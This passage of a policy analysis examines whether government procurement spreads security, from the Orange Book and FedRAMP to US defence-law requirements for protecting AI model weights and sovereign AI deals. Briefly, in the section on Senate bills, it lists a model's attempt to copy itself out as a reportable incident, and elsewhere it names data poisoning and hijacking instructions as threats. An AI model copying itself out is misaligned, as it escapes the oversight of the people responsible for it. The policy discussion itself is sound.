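Lipner concludes that the Orange Book did more harm than good. He argues that the government was too small a market to change how companies built their products, and that neither commercial nor government customers valued the particular changes the government asked for. Researchers and companies spent years on label systems and documents that few people used. When independent researchers began publishing flaws in commercial software in the late 1990s, rated products proved no more resistant than unrated ones. By 2014 the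 American successor to the centre had decided that evaluating whole operating systems wasn't worth the cost.

He concedes that the features C2 required are now common, that the scheme made companies take security more seriously, and that it led to a system under which many countries accept each other's evaluations. He leaves open whether companies would have added the C2 features anyway. They probably would have added many of them, since businesses also wanted to know which employee had changed a file, but perhaps later and less consistently.

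Lipner knows the subject well, having helped with the early Air Force research and reviewed the Orange Book before publication. He also has a stake in the answer, as the person who cancelled the VAX kernel because the market was too small. The tenders suggest a somewhat different explanation. Agencies that needed to keep secrets from some of their own users could have refused to buy anything below B2, but they rarely did, even though some of them had been asking for systems with that kind of protection since 1970. The demand that Digital saw in 1990 therefore came from the few agencies that would hold out for security, and it must have been much smaller than the whole government's. The government didn't use the buying power it had, and nobody can know whether it would have been a large enough customer if it had been firmer.

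High-assurance research did reach commercial customers by another route. LOCK cost $23 million, and turning it into the military mail system, which was running by 1994, cost about $9 million more. Its security design then became the basis of Sidewinder, a commercial firewall (a program that filters traffic between a company's network and the internet). Businesses bought Sidewinder because they wanted a firewall, not because they wanted A1, and the government had already paid for a good design. Smith had worked on the project and the company sold the product, so his account is friendly.

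### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, which began in 2011, is the US government's security authorisation scheme for cloud services. Before then, each agency checked each supplier itself. Now an outside assessor, normally paid by the supplier, checks the service against a government list of security controls, and agencies can reuse the result. The list has 156 controls at the low level, 323 at moderate and 410 at high.

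The federal government is a modest customer here too, spending a little over $100 billion a year on information technology, roughly 2 per cent of the world total. Still, the big cloud companies all joined, and cost must be part of the reason. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported suppliers' estimates of a few hundred thousand to several million dollars for one authorisation. A large cloud company could recover that from a single contract, although the expense could keep a small software company out of the market.

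Enforcement of FedRAMP has been uneven. The White House told agencies in 2011 to use it. In 2019 the GAO found that authorisations at the 24 largest agencies had risen from 390 to 926 in two years, but 15 of those agencies admitted to using services that had not been through FedRAMP. One agency used 90 such services, and the other 14 used 157 between them.

Other customers gain more when a company meets the standard in its ordinary cloud than when it builds a separate product for government. Google and Microsoft obtained the high authorisation for parts of their ordinary public clouds, so a shop or a hospital can use machines and procedures that passed the same checks. Amazon obtained its high authorisation for GovCloud, a separate set of data centres for government work, and a moderate one for its ordinary American regions, so its commercial customers benefit to some extent but don't get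 the highest standard.

A service with FedRAMP authorisation can still be vulnerable to attack by a state. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to get into email accounts on the company's FedRAMP-authorised cloud service, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. A government review board called the intrusion preventable and recommended that FedRAMP be able to order special reviews after serious incidents. The list of controls was useful for checking whether Microsoft had certain protections, but much less useful for finding a forgotten key that a determined state could use.

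That theft did lead to one useful improvement for ordinary customers. The State Department noticed the intruders because it had paid for a more expensive subscription with detailed activity logs. Many customers with cheaper subscriptions couldn't have seen the same evidence. After pressure from US officials, Microsoft agreed to include more of those logs in cheaper subscriptions at no extra charge. The threat of bad publicity did more to spread the feature than the State Department's purchase did.

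### Trusted Foundry

The Pentagon also tried to buy security from the chip industry, where it was a demanding but very small customer. In the early 2000s advanced chip manufacturing was moving to Asia, and officials feared that an adversary could copy a military chip's design at the factory or insert a hidden flaw. In 2004 the defence department and the NSA signed a contract with IBM, reportedly worth about $600 million over ten years, for access to its American factories, where staff with security clearances handled the sensitive work. The department later accredited dozens of smaller suppliers for other steps, such as packaging and testing, and its rules now require accredited suppliers for chips custom-made for military use.

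The contract gave the government access to a production line that IBM ran mainly for commercial customers. It was worth about $60 million a year, far less than the $2.5 billion IBM had announced for its new chip plant in New York State or worldwide chip sales of over $200 billion. Other customers had no reason to pay for staff with security clearances, and there is little sign that any asked for them.

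The department enforced a strict standard but couldn't keep its supplier. In 2014 IBM agreed to pay GlobalFoundries, a company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, $1.5 billion to take over IBM's loss-making chip business. The GAO told Congress in 2015 that the department's future access to trusted advanced chips was uncertain. In 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing the next generation of chips because it was too expensive, so the most advanced chips came from companies outside the programme. Defence officials have since put more effort into checking chips from ordinary factories.

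The military was once the chip industry's main customer. In his 1971 history of the industry, the economist John Tilton estimated that all of America's integrated circuits went to defence work in 1962, and 37 per cent in 1968. Over the same period the average price fell from $50 to about $2.33, and chips became cheap enough for commercial computers. The military was paying for small size and reliability, which other buyers also wanted, so this is better evidence that a buyer's market share matters than that security spreads to commercial products. By the time of Trusted Foundry, the military's share of the chip market was around 1 per cent.

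### When the security reached other buyers

A company compares the cost of meeting the government's condition with the margin it would lose by ignoring it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company sells $1 billion of an operating system a year and keeps 40 per cent of sales as margin. Agencies provide 5 per cent of its revenue and will refuse an unrated product. If it ignored the condition, it would lose $50 million in sales a year, or $20 million in margin.

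With $20 million at stake, a C2-like standard that costs $5 million a year is worth meeting, even if no other customer notices. A harder standard might cost $10 million a year and slow the product enough that 3 per cent of commercial customers leave, which would lose the company another $11.4 million in margin (3 per cent of $950 million, times 0.4). The total, $21.4 million, is more than the $20 million at stake, so the company would ignore the standard or sell agencies a separate version.

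| | Easy standard | Hard standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly cost of the work | $5 million | $10 million |
| Margin lost from commercial customers | None | $11.4 million |
| Worth meeting if agencies buy 5 per cent and all insist? | Yes | No |
| Worth meeting if agencies buy 5 per cent and half insist? | Yes | No |
| Worth meeting if agencies buy 20 per cent and all insist? | Yes | Yes |

The government's share of the market matters most when a security standard is hard to meet. C2 and FedRAMP's moderate level spread even though the government was a small customer, because they were cheap enough that sales to a small customer could justify meeting them. B2 and higher levels would have needed a much larger customer. The STU-III secure telephone had such a customer, because the government was the main buyer of the whole product.

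Companies often reject a harder security standard for reasons other than its engineering cost. In the example, the company rejects it mainly because it would drive away commercial customers. LOCK's extra 26 per cent was affordable, but Digital's kernel arrived late, on old hardware, without Ethernet and under export restrictions. For a seller whose products change every few months, a standard that delays each release could cost far more than the guards and engineers.

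Government buying helps other customers most when suppliers sell everyone the same version. Companies put C2 features in their standard products because a second version would have been more trouble. For B1, it was easiest to build a separate, slower system for the agencies that wanted security labels. The government often prefers a separate product, as with the classified clouds, which removes the supplier's reason to improve the product it sells to everyone else.

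Enforcement is the condition that governments control most directly, but an official who refuses an unrated product may get a slower computer, a higher price or a complaint from a losing bidder. In the table, a company would still meet the easy standard if half the agencies gave in, because it would have $10 million at stake and a $5 million bill. It would not meet the hard standard even if every agency insisted, unless agencies also bought much more. A firm rule would therefore probably not have saved the VAX kernel by itself. But makers were deciding in the 1980s whether to spend years on such products, and agencies that kept buying unrated systems gave them good reason to expect that no buyer would insist on an A1 system.

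## What have government buyers asked of frontier AI developers?

In December 2025 Congress ordered the Pentagon to write security standards for the AI systems it buys and to make its contractors meet them. The order, section 1513 of the annual defence policy law (the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026), covers model weights and lists theft among the risks, so it could become a modern Orange Book for AI. Almost a year later the Pentagon appears to have published no standards. It has pressed developers much harder over how it may use their models than over protecting them from theft.

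### What section 1513 requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reprinted in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires the defence secretary to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards. The framework must address insider threats in the defence department's workforce, counterfeit parts, poisoned training data, tampering by adversaries, and the "unintended exposure or theft of artificial intelligence systems or data".

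Congress wanted more protection where theft would do more harm. The framework must give priority to the most capable systems, which attackers want most. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of "national security systems", the government's term for computers used in intelligence, military command and classified work. Because the term also covers fairly ordinary Secret networks, the Pentagon could satisfy Congress with something well short of SL5, the level at which RAND calls for protection equivalent to the rules for the most sensitive intelligence.

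The section applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under a contract "or other agreement". It covers each AI system the department acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, training data and weights.

How much of a developer's business section 1513 covers depends on how lawyers read it. If the Pentagon buys a developer's ordinary commercial model and runs it on a government server, the same weights are also on the cloud machines that serve other customers and the research machines where the developer trained the model. On a broad reading, section 1513 covers all of these machines, because each holds a component of a system that the department acquired. On a narrow reading, it covers only the government server, because Congress described the framework's purpose as reducing risks to the department from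 its use of AI. Developers' lawyers would probably also quote Congress's requirement that the rules be "narrowly tailored" to the technology each contractor handles.

A developer might also sell the Pentagon a specially trained version and argue that the rules cover only that version. Even on the broad reading, the section might not protect a new model that the developer hasn't sold to the Pentagon, although a rival state may want that model most.

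### Weighing security against speed

When the defence secretary imposes these rules, he must consider their costs and benefits to the department and to the country's national security and technological leadership. Unlike the bank in the earlier example, officials can count harm to people who never bought the model, but they must also count the cost of slowing AI down. In that example, SL5 cost $2 billion a year and had an expected benefit to society of $15 billion. An official who thought the resulting delays would cost the country another $13 billion a year could reject SL5.

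Section 1513 contains no money. The Pentagon's implementation plan must identify "funding mechanisms", which leaves open whether the government or the developer would pay.

### The route through DFARS and CMMC

The defence secretary must put the requirements into contracts by amending the department's contract rules (the DFARS) or by "other similar action". The framework must also build on existing schemes such as CMMC, the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors.

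CMMC is an awkward base for protecting weights. It is designed to protect sensitive government information that contractors hold, such as drawings of a missile part, and a developer's own weights are not government information. Its middle level, which applies to many contractors, has 110 requirements, such as access controls and activity logs, taken from a standard by NIST, the civilian standards agency. Meeting them would probably get a developer to about SL2 at most.

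Another gap is that DFARS clauses don't automatically apply to "other transactions", a flexible type of agreement exempt from most purchasing rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon is one of these. Congress included other transactions in section 1513, but officials would have to write the security terms into each agreement, so amending the DFARS alone could miss the most important companies.

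Supporters expect the rules to spread beyond defence. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues that the rules create market incentives for suppliers to take security seriously. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, says they may help set standards for the general market. The Orange Book's history suggests this is plausible for cheap requirements but unlikely for expensive ones, which suppliers tend to meet in a separate product.

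Enforcement could be stricter this time. Freshfields' *AI supply chain and security*, a law firm's commentary, describes a steady run of settlements in 2025 with companies that had accepted the Pentagon's cybersecurity terms without meeting them. A developer that signed a weight-security clause and ignored it could face a similar case if the clause was specific enough for a court to judge compliance.

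### Progress by December 2026

Congress set no deadline in section 1513 for the framework or the contract rules, only for a progress update that the Pentagon had to give the defence committees within 180 days, by 16 June 2026. That update does not appear to be public. According to *AI Framework for CMMC*, by Elevate Consult, a compliance consultancy that sells help with these rules, the framework is still in development and has no date.

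CMMC is a discouraging precedent for how quickly the AI rules might take shape. Crowell & Moring note that it began with a provision in the defence act for fiscal 2020 and became final only in autumn 2025. At that pace, the AI rules would become final in late 2031.

In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended CMMC's second phase, which would have introduced checks by outside assessors this autumn (Harper 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). Small and medium-sized suppliers had complained about the cost. The department asked for comments and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. For now, contractors mostly assess themselves, with some government checks.

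The pause weakens the assurance that section 1513 could provide. If the AI rules took effect today through CMMC, a developer would largely assess its own protection against foreign intelligence services. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, reasonably criticizes the old scheme because "compliance doesn't equal security", and she wants continuous checks instead of occasional ones. Continuous checks could suit weight security better, but the department hasn't yet decided what will replace the outside assessments.

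In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, defence secretary Pete Hegseth also wrote that "speed wins". He told officials to get the latest models into use within 30 days of their public release and to make this a primary criterion when choosing suppliers. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, take the memo as a sign of how the Pentagon will weigh security against delay under section 1513. They suggest that Congress will have to be persistent if it wants the risks taken seriously. A security measure that delayed each new model by a month would use up all 30 days.

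Section 1512 has firmer dates but a narrower subject. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the Pentagon had 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover threats such as tampering, data leaks, hidden instructions that hijack a model, and "model extraction", which usually means rebuilding a model from its answers. By 31 August 2026 the defence secretary also had to report to the armed services committees on how well the department's practices work, where the gaps are, and the risks of its staff using unauthorised or foreign AI.

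That report does not seem to be public either, and the law does not require the Pentagon to publish it. Even a frank report to Congress would mainly cover the department's own use of AI. It could recommend security conditions for suppliers, but section 1512 imposes none on a developer's research machines.

### What the Pentagon has bought

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These ceilings are poor indicators of actual spending. When OpenAI's agreement was announced, the department committed just under $2 million, about 1 per cent of the maximum.

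Civilian agencies got an even better deal. In August 2025, OpenAI offered each federal agency a year of ChatGPT for $1, and Anthropic and Google made similar offers. The developers presumably hoped these customers would pay more later. A buyer paying $1 shows no sign of paying extra for security and is in a poor position to ask for expensive protection.

Several developers have put models on classified systems. In late 2024 Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through the software company Palantir, on Amazon's cloud for Secret work. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to run their technology on its classified networks: Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia,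 OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls this a historic step.

As with the classified clouds, agencies refuse to use a model for secret files outside these networks, so they value security enough to require it for their own files and their own copy of the model.

### One copy among many

The table follows a single set of weights through the places where a thief could find it.

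| Where the weights are | Who protects them | What the US government has required as a customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A classified network | Cleared staff, under government rules | Isolation, clearances, physical security |
| A cloud service for less sensitive government work | The cloud company or the developer | FedRAMP or the Pentagon's cloud controls |
| The developer's commercial service | The developer and its cloud companies | Nothing specific to weights so far |
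| Research and training machines | The developer | Nothing specific to weights so far |

The last two rows would change if the Pentagon adopted the broad reading of section 1513.

Government data centres wouldn't change those rows by themselves. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, because agencies would use AI with some of their most sensitive data. These data centres were to resist attacks by the most capable states. The plan also recommended new technical standards for them and wider use of classified computing.

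In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave officials 90 days to draw up a roadmap for computing resources that should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements". The work depends on funding from Congress.

These sites could still help developers indirectly. If the government pays engineers to work out how to run a large model in a building that can withstand attacks by a top state, a developer could copy the design. Developers would benefit much more directly if they also trained their models at these sites, but the plan and the memorandum mainly concern the government's own use of AI. A developer that trained elsewhere would also keep its original copy of the weights elsewhere.

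### The fight over terms of use

The Pentagon has shown that it will reject a leading model over a contract term. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude, wording that a January memo from Hegseth had told officials to put into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for suppliers that a hostile state might exploit.

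Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation and the president's order. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. The dispute was still going on in October, according to Vincent.

By the tests set out earlier, this is strong evidence of what the buyer wants. The Pentagon publicly gave up a model it was already using on classified systems, at some inconvenience to its own staff. In May it signed agreements with eight other companies, allowing it to use their technology "for lawful operational use".

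The dispute may also have made section 1513 less useful, because the section covers only companies that have an agreement with the defence department. If Anthropic stays out of Pentagon contracts, one of the world's most capable developers will not be covered by the main law that could require it to protect its weights.

Trump's June memorandum turned part of the dispute into general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company or adversary can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system the military depends on. They must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. Those policies also call for rigorous testing of the confidentiality of AI systems, so in theory an agency could end its contract with a developer whose weights were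 repeatedly stolen. But the testing passage concerns systems used by the national security agencies and does not specifically mention a supplier's research machines.

The demand that nobody be able to switch a model off may lead to more copies of its weights. An agency that holds the weights itself is better protected if the supplier changes its mind. An open-weight model is safer still in this respect, and the memorandum tells agencies to use open-source AI as well as commercial products. Nvidia, one of the eight companies in the May agreements, publishes the weights of its own models. A buyer with these priorities has some reason to want its own copy well guarded, but little reason to prefer a supplier that keeps its weights secret.

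The government has also put conditions on what models tell their users. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Under the order, contracts must make the supplier pay for removing a model if the government ends the contract because the supplier broke these terms. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the head of defence contracting policy, whose office also maintains the DFARS, sent guidance on this to Pentagon purchasing officials in October 2026. Purchasing officials therefore have instructions on this demand, but the security rules from section 1513 are still unwritten.

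### Voluntary help for developers

The government worries about stolen weights but has mostly responded by offering help. The June memorandum gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to set up partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. They can share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, simulate attacks, improve the security of data centres, and support research that companies can't do alone. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the aim as preventing foreign adversaries from stealing, copying or compromising the models.

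This help would cover the developer's main systems, which the enclave rules leave out. But the government is acting as a helper rather than a customer, so a developer that declines loses no sales. Section 6601 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 takes a similar approach. According to Lawfare, it has the NSA's AI Security Center write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by states.

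The strictest protections for developers' own models may apply during a government review before release. An executive order that Trump signed shortly before the memorandum encourages developers to submit powerful new models to the government for 30 days. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites reports that the models would stay in high-security environments during that time, with detailed access records and limits on the developer's own employees. If so, the government has asked developers to restrict their staff's access to some of their most valuable weights. The review is voluntary, though, and the model returns to normal use after a month. A state could wait until then, or steal an earlier version from the training machines.

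The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives its contents. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that companies developing frontier models should do the following:

- monitor what their models can do and how they behave, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and models that hack other systems
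- have an internal team check that these controls work
- have an outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results

Mascellino's account of the two-page accord does not mention weight theft. The cyber risks it mentions are those that models pose to others. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulation, and the government did not make its purchases depend on it.

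Reuters reported on 3 December that the White House wants the AI companies to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If those standards cover theft, an auditor who already has access to a developer's controls could check how it guards its weights.

### Bills that would require reports of theft

Two bills in the Senate would give the Pentagon some of the information that a security-minded customer would want. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the first, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), in June. Its list of incidents includes the theft of weights, credible evidence of attempted theft, and a model's attempt to copy itself out. Other items on the list refer to systems provided to the department, but the item on weights refers to any AI model, so it seems to include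 thefts from a developer's commercial or research machines.

Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the second bill in October. As Vincent describes it, companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more would have to report who has access to their weights and what measures protect them. They would also have to report a theft within 72 hours of discovering it and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

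Neither reporting duty requires a developer to be secure. Under the October bill, a developer at SL2 could keep its contract as long as it described its SL2 controls honestly, and the bill's security guidance is voluntary. But officials who knew how well each supplier guarded its weights could start using that to choose between suppliers. Commercial customers can't do this today because they have little evidence to compare.

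Each of the 2025 agreements would meet the bill's $100 million threshold if its ceiling counts, but might not if only actual spending counts.

### The government's share of revenue

Contract values give a rough idea of how much government business is worth to a frontier developer. At its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion, Anthropic takes in $67.2 billion a year. Its 2025 Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Even if the relationship had survived and the Pentagon had spent the full amount, the agreement would have supplied about 0.15 per cent of Anthropic's current revenue.

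This estimate leaves out other agencies, secret contracts, and sales through companies such as Palantir and Amazon. A more generous one starts from the federal technology budget of a little over $100 billion a year. If agencies spent 5 per cent of that on frontier models and split it equally among four developers, each would receive $1.25 billion a year.

| Assumption | Yearly government revenue for one developer | Share of $67.2 billion |
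| --- | --- | --- |
| Pentagon spends a $200 million ceiling over two years | $100 million | 0.15% |
| Pentagon spends $200 million every year | $200 million | 0.3% |
| Agencies spend 5% of the federal technology budget on four developers | $1.25 billion | 1.9% |

The share is larger for a developer with lower revenue. OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025, so a full $200 million that year would have been 1.5 per cent of its revenue. Revenue has since grown so fast that the same contract is now a much smaller share. Government spending on AI is also growing, but the share will rise only if that spending grows faster than commercial sales.

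These shares alone are too small to pay for SL5. If a developer keeps 40 per cent of its sales as margin, as in the earlier invented example, $200 million of government business yields $80 million a year. SL5 cost $2 billion a year in the other example, 25 times as much. Even the most generous row of the table gives a margin of $500 million.

But the government's power over a developer goes beyond its own spending. The supply-chain designation threatened Anthropic's sales to defence contractors as well as to the Pentagon. Anthropic still refused to change its terms, presumably because it thought giving in would also hurt the company, for example by damaging the trust of its staff and customers. Anthropic would not have the same objection to a demand for better weight security, since it already says it wants the whole industry to reach roughly SL4 once models become dangerous enough.

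## Do buyers of sovereign AI want the weights defended?

Governments outside the United States are also buying AI on a large scale, and many want what they call sovereign AI, which a state buys or builds to run under its own control or jurisdiction. So far these buyers have mostly asked developers for things other than protection of the weights, although they look like the customers most likely to ask for it, because they worry openly about foreign states and some can spend billions.

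### What the buyers want

Governments that buy sovereign AI usually want some mix of four things: data that stays under their own law, a service that no foreign government or supplier can switch off, data centres on their own territory, and local people who can run them. Khaleej Times' *Sovereign AI is helping power the UAE's next era of competitiveness* describes this approach in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which treats its data, culture and knowledge as strategic assets and wants local companies to build AI from their own data. A state could achieve all four aims even if foreign spy agencies had already copied the model's weights.

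The fear of a switch-off became much more concrete in June 2026, when a US order led Anthropic to turn off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department issued the order as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company. The US had never before applied export controls to both AI models and access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

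Two weeks later Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but he kept the controls on everyone else and on Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He later withdrew all the controls. By then, *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI* (Hsiao, 2026) had already described a worldwide reaction. For a ministry in Ottawa or Berlin, the United States was the state that had just interrupted its AI service. Better protection of Anthropic's weights would not have prevented the interruption, because nobody had stolen them.

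### Security terms in four programmes

| Programme | What the buyer gets | Main threat in the terms | Treatment of weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | A very large data centre with American chips and partners | Chips or access reaching China | No published terms |
| European Commission's sovereign cloud tender | Cloud services for EU institutions | Foreign law and dependence on foreign suppliers | Credit for models developed and hosted under EU control |
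| British defence ministry's contract with Google | A cloud cut off from the internet | Spies and hackers after military data | Isolation protects any copy on the site |
| South Korea's national model project | Korean-made models | Dependence on foreign models | Teams publish them |

The Gulf programme is the largest. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of a one-gigawatt data centre, the start of a planned five-gigawatt campus (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42, a state-backed Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the consortium. *Introducing Stargate UAE* (OpenAI) describes OpenAI's part as the first of a series of partnerships that help governments build "sovereign AI capability in coordination with the U.S. government". Emirati officials hope to serve other countries' sovereign AI from the same site, according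 to Digital Watch's *Stargate UAE marks a bold $30bn leap in AI infrastructure*.

In public, UAE and US officials treated security mainly as a matter of preventing diversion, in which goods approved for one buyer end up with another. The UAE's ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, told The National (2025) that American companies' involvement would protect chips and other technology from "diversion or unauthorised access". The National also reported that David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, thought diversion was easy to prevent because AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase".

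Sacks had a good point about chips. In November 2025 the US approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips for G42 and the same number for Humain, a Saudi company. Each order would fill nearly 500 server racks weighing more than a tonne apiece, which an inspector can count. Model weights are more like diamonds, because they fit on a few portable drives. A thief can also copy them and leave the originals in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing.

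The European Commission mainly wants to avoid depending on outsiders. In October 2025 it published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework for scoring bids in a tender worth up to €180 million. The supply chain counts for 20 per cent of the sovereignty score, and security and compliance for 10 per cent. Bidders gain credit if Europeans control the encryption keys, and if Europeans develop, train and host the AI models. The Commission did not specify how strong an attacker those models must withstand.

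France's SecNumCloud scheme, which certifies cloud services for sensitive data, is stricter about ownership. A single shareholder from outside the EU may hold no more than 24 per cent of a provider, and all such shareholders together no more than 39 per cent. These limits address a real risk that foreign governments will obtain data through a provider's owners. In June 2025 Microsoft's legal director in France told a Senate inquiry, under oath, that he could not guarantee that French public data would never go to American authorities without French consent. But a wholly French company can still have weak defences against a Russian or Chinese intelligence service.

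The British contract comes closest to protecting weights. In September 2025 Google announced a £400 million deal to supply the Ministry of Defence with an air-gapped cloud in the United Kingdom. It would be hard to steal anything from such a site, including a model. But as with the American enclaves, the ministry is protecting its own files, and Google keeps the original weights of its models elsewhere.

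South Korea avoids the problem by publishing its models. In August 2025 the government chose five teams to build national models, with about 530 billion won ($390 million) of support, and expected them to release their models for others to use. The following January, judges checking whether the weights were Korean dropped the internet company Naver, partly because its model used a component from Alibaba's Qwen. They had little reason to check whether the weights were secret, since the teams were expected to release them.

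### Why independence spreads the weights

A buyer who fears being cut off will want a copy of the model on its own soil. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector that would run in German data centres. Every new site gives thieves another target, as it does when companies host models privately.

Sovereign buyers pose a risk that banks do not, because the host government could steal the weights itself. It controls the police, the building permits and perhaps the company that employs the guards. Even a trustworthy host might employ people who work for a third country. When Microsoft considered sending advanced models to the UAE in 2024, its president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company might build a "vault within a vault", a separate area of the data centre that few people could enter.

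Sealed chips could also protect the weights from the host if the developer controlled the decryption key. But the developer could then withhold the key, and its home government could order it to. A buyer worried about being cut off would want to hold the key itself, which would let it read the weights. Such a buyer therefore has a reason to refuse one of the better protections available.

Open weights remove this conflict because they need no key. The UAE has taken this route alongside its American deals. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* notes that an Abu Dhabi university, working with G42 and the American chip company Cerebras, built its K2 Think model on Alibaba's open Qwen. The UAE has also committed between $35 billion and $59 billion to data centres in France, and its AI investment company, MGX, backs the French developer Mistral. The paper treats these investments as a hedge against needing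 American permission.

Some people also doubt that weights are worth much protection. According to a commentary in Fortune (2025), developers replace weights faster than governments can make policy, while chips, data and skilled workers last. An official who agrees will spend the budget on buildings and training. This makes sense for a country that wants a useful service, because models lose value quickly, but less sense for the victims of a stolen model, because the model can still write malicious software after its developer has released a better one.

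### What the exporting state demands

The United States makes most of the technology that these buyers want, so it can set conditions for supplying it. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Biden administration let Microsoft supply G42 with advanced AI technology in 2024 only if G42 cut its ties with Chinese technology companies. That year the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, created a programme for approving foreign data centres in advance. Operators had to meet physical, cyber and personnel security standards and could not have certain military and intelligence ties.

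In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended export controls to model weights. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, roughly the next generation of models at the time, including some weights produced abroad. Approved data centres would have had to meet baseline security obligations from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

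The US therefore came close to requiring foreign hosts to guard weights as a condition of getting American technology. But the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule, including the control on weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The security conditions on individual deals are hard to judge. When the US approved 35,000 chips each for G42 and Humain, it required both to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Bloomberg's Hawkins reports in *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* that people familiar with the approvals would not describe those requirements. They may have included strong protection for weights,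 but other buyers can't copy the terms if they are secret.

In July 2026 the US dropped much of this for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) says that Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can receive advanced chips without a licence. So can eight American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. BIS justified the rule on trade and diversion grounds and did not mention model weights. The rule does make it easier for the American companies to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centres.

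In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) conclude that G42 can now host frontier models without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. They think this may make weights harder to protect, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. They found no new Emirati security commitments, and they expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for similar treatment.

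They also warned that the change had removed limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres. The November rule seems to close most of that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model. The July rule left licence requirements of this kind in force for the UAE, so G42 should need a licence too.

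The November rule might make a stolen model slightly less useful, because a Chinese company would have more trouble renting foreign chips to run it. The rule doesn't make theft harder.

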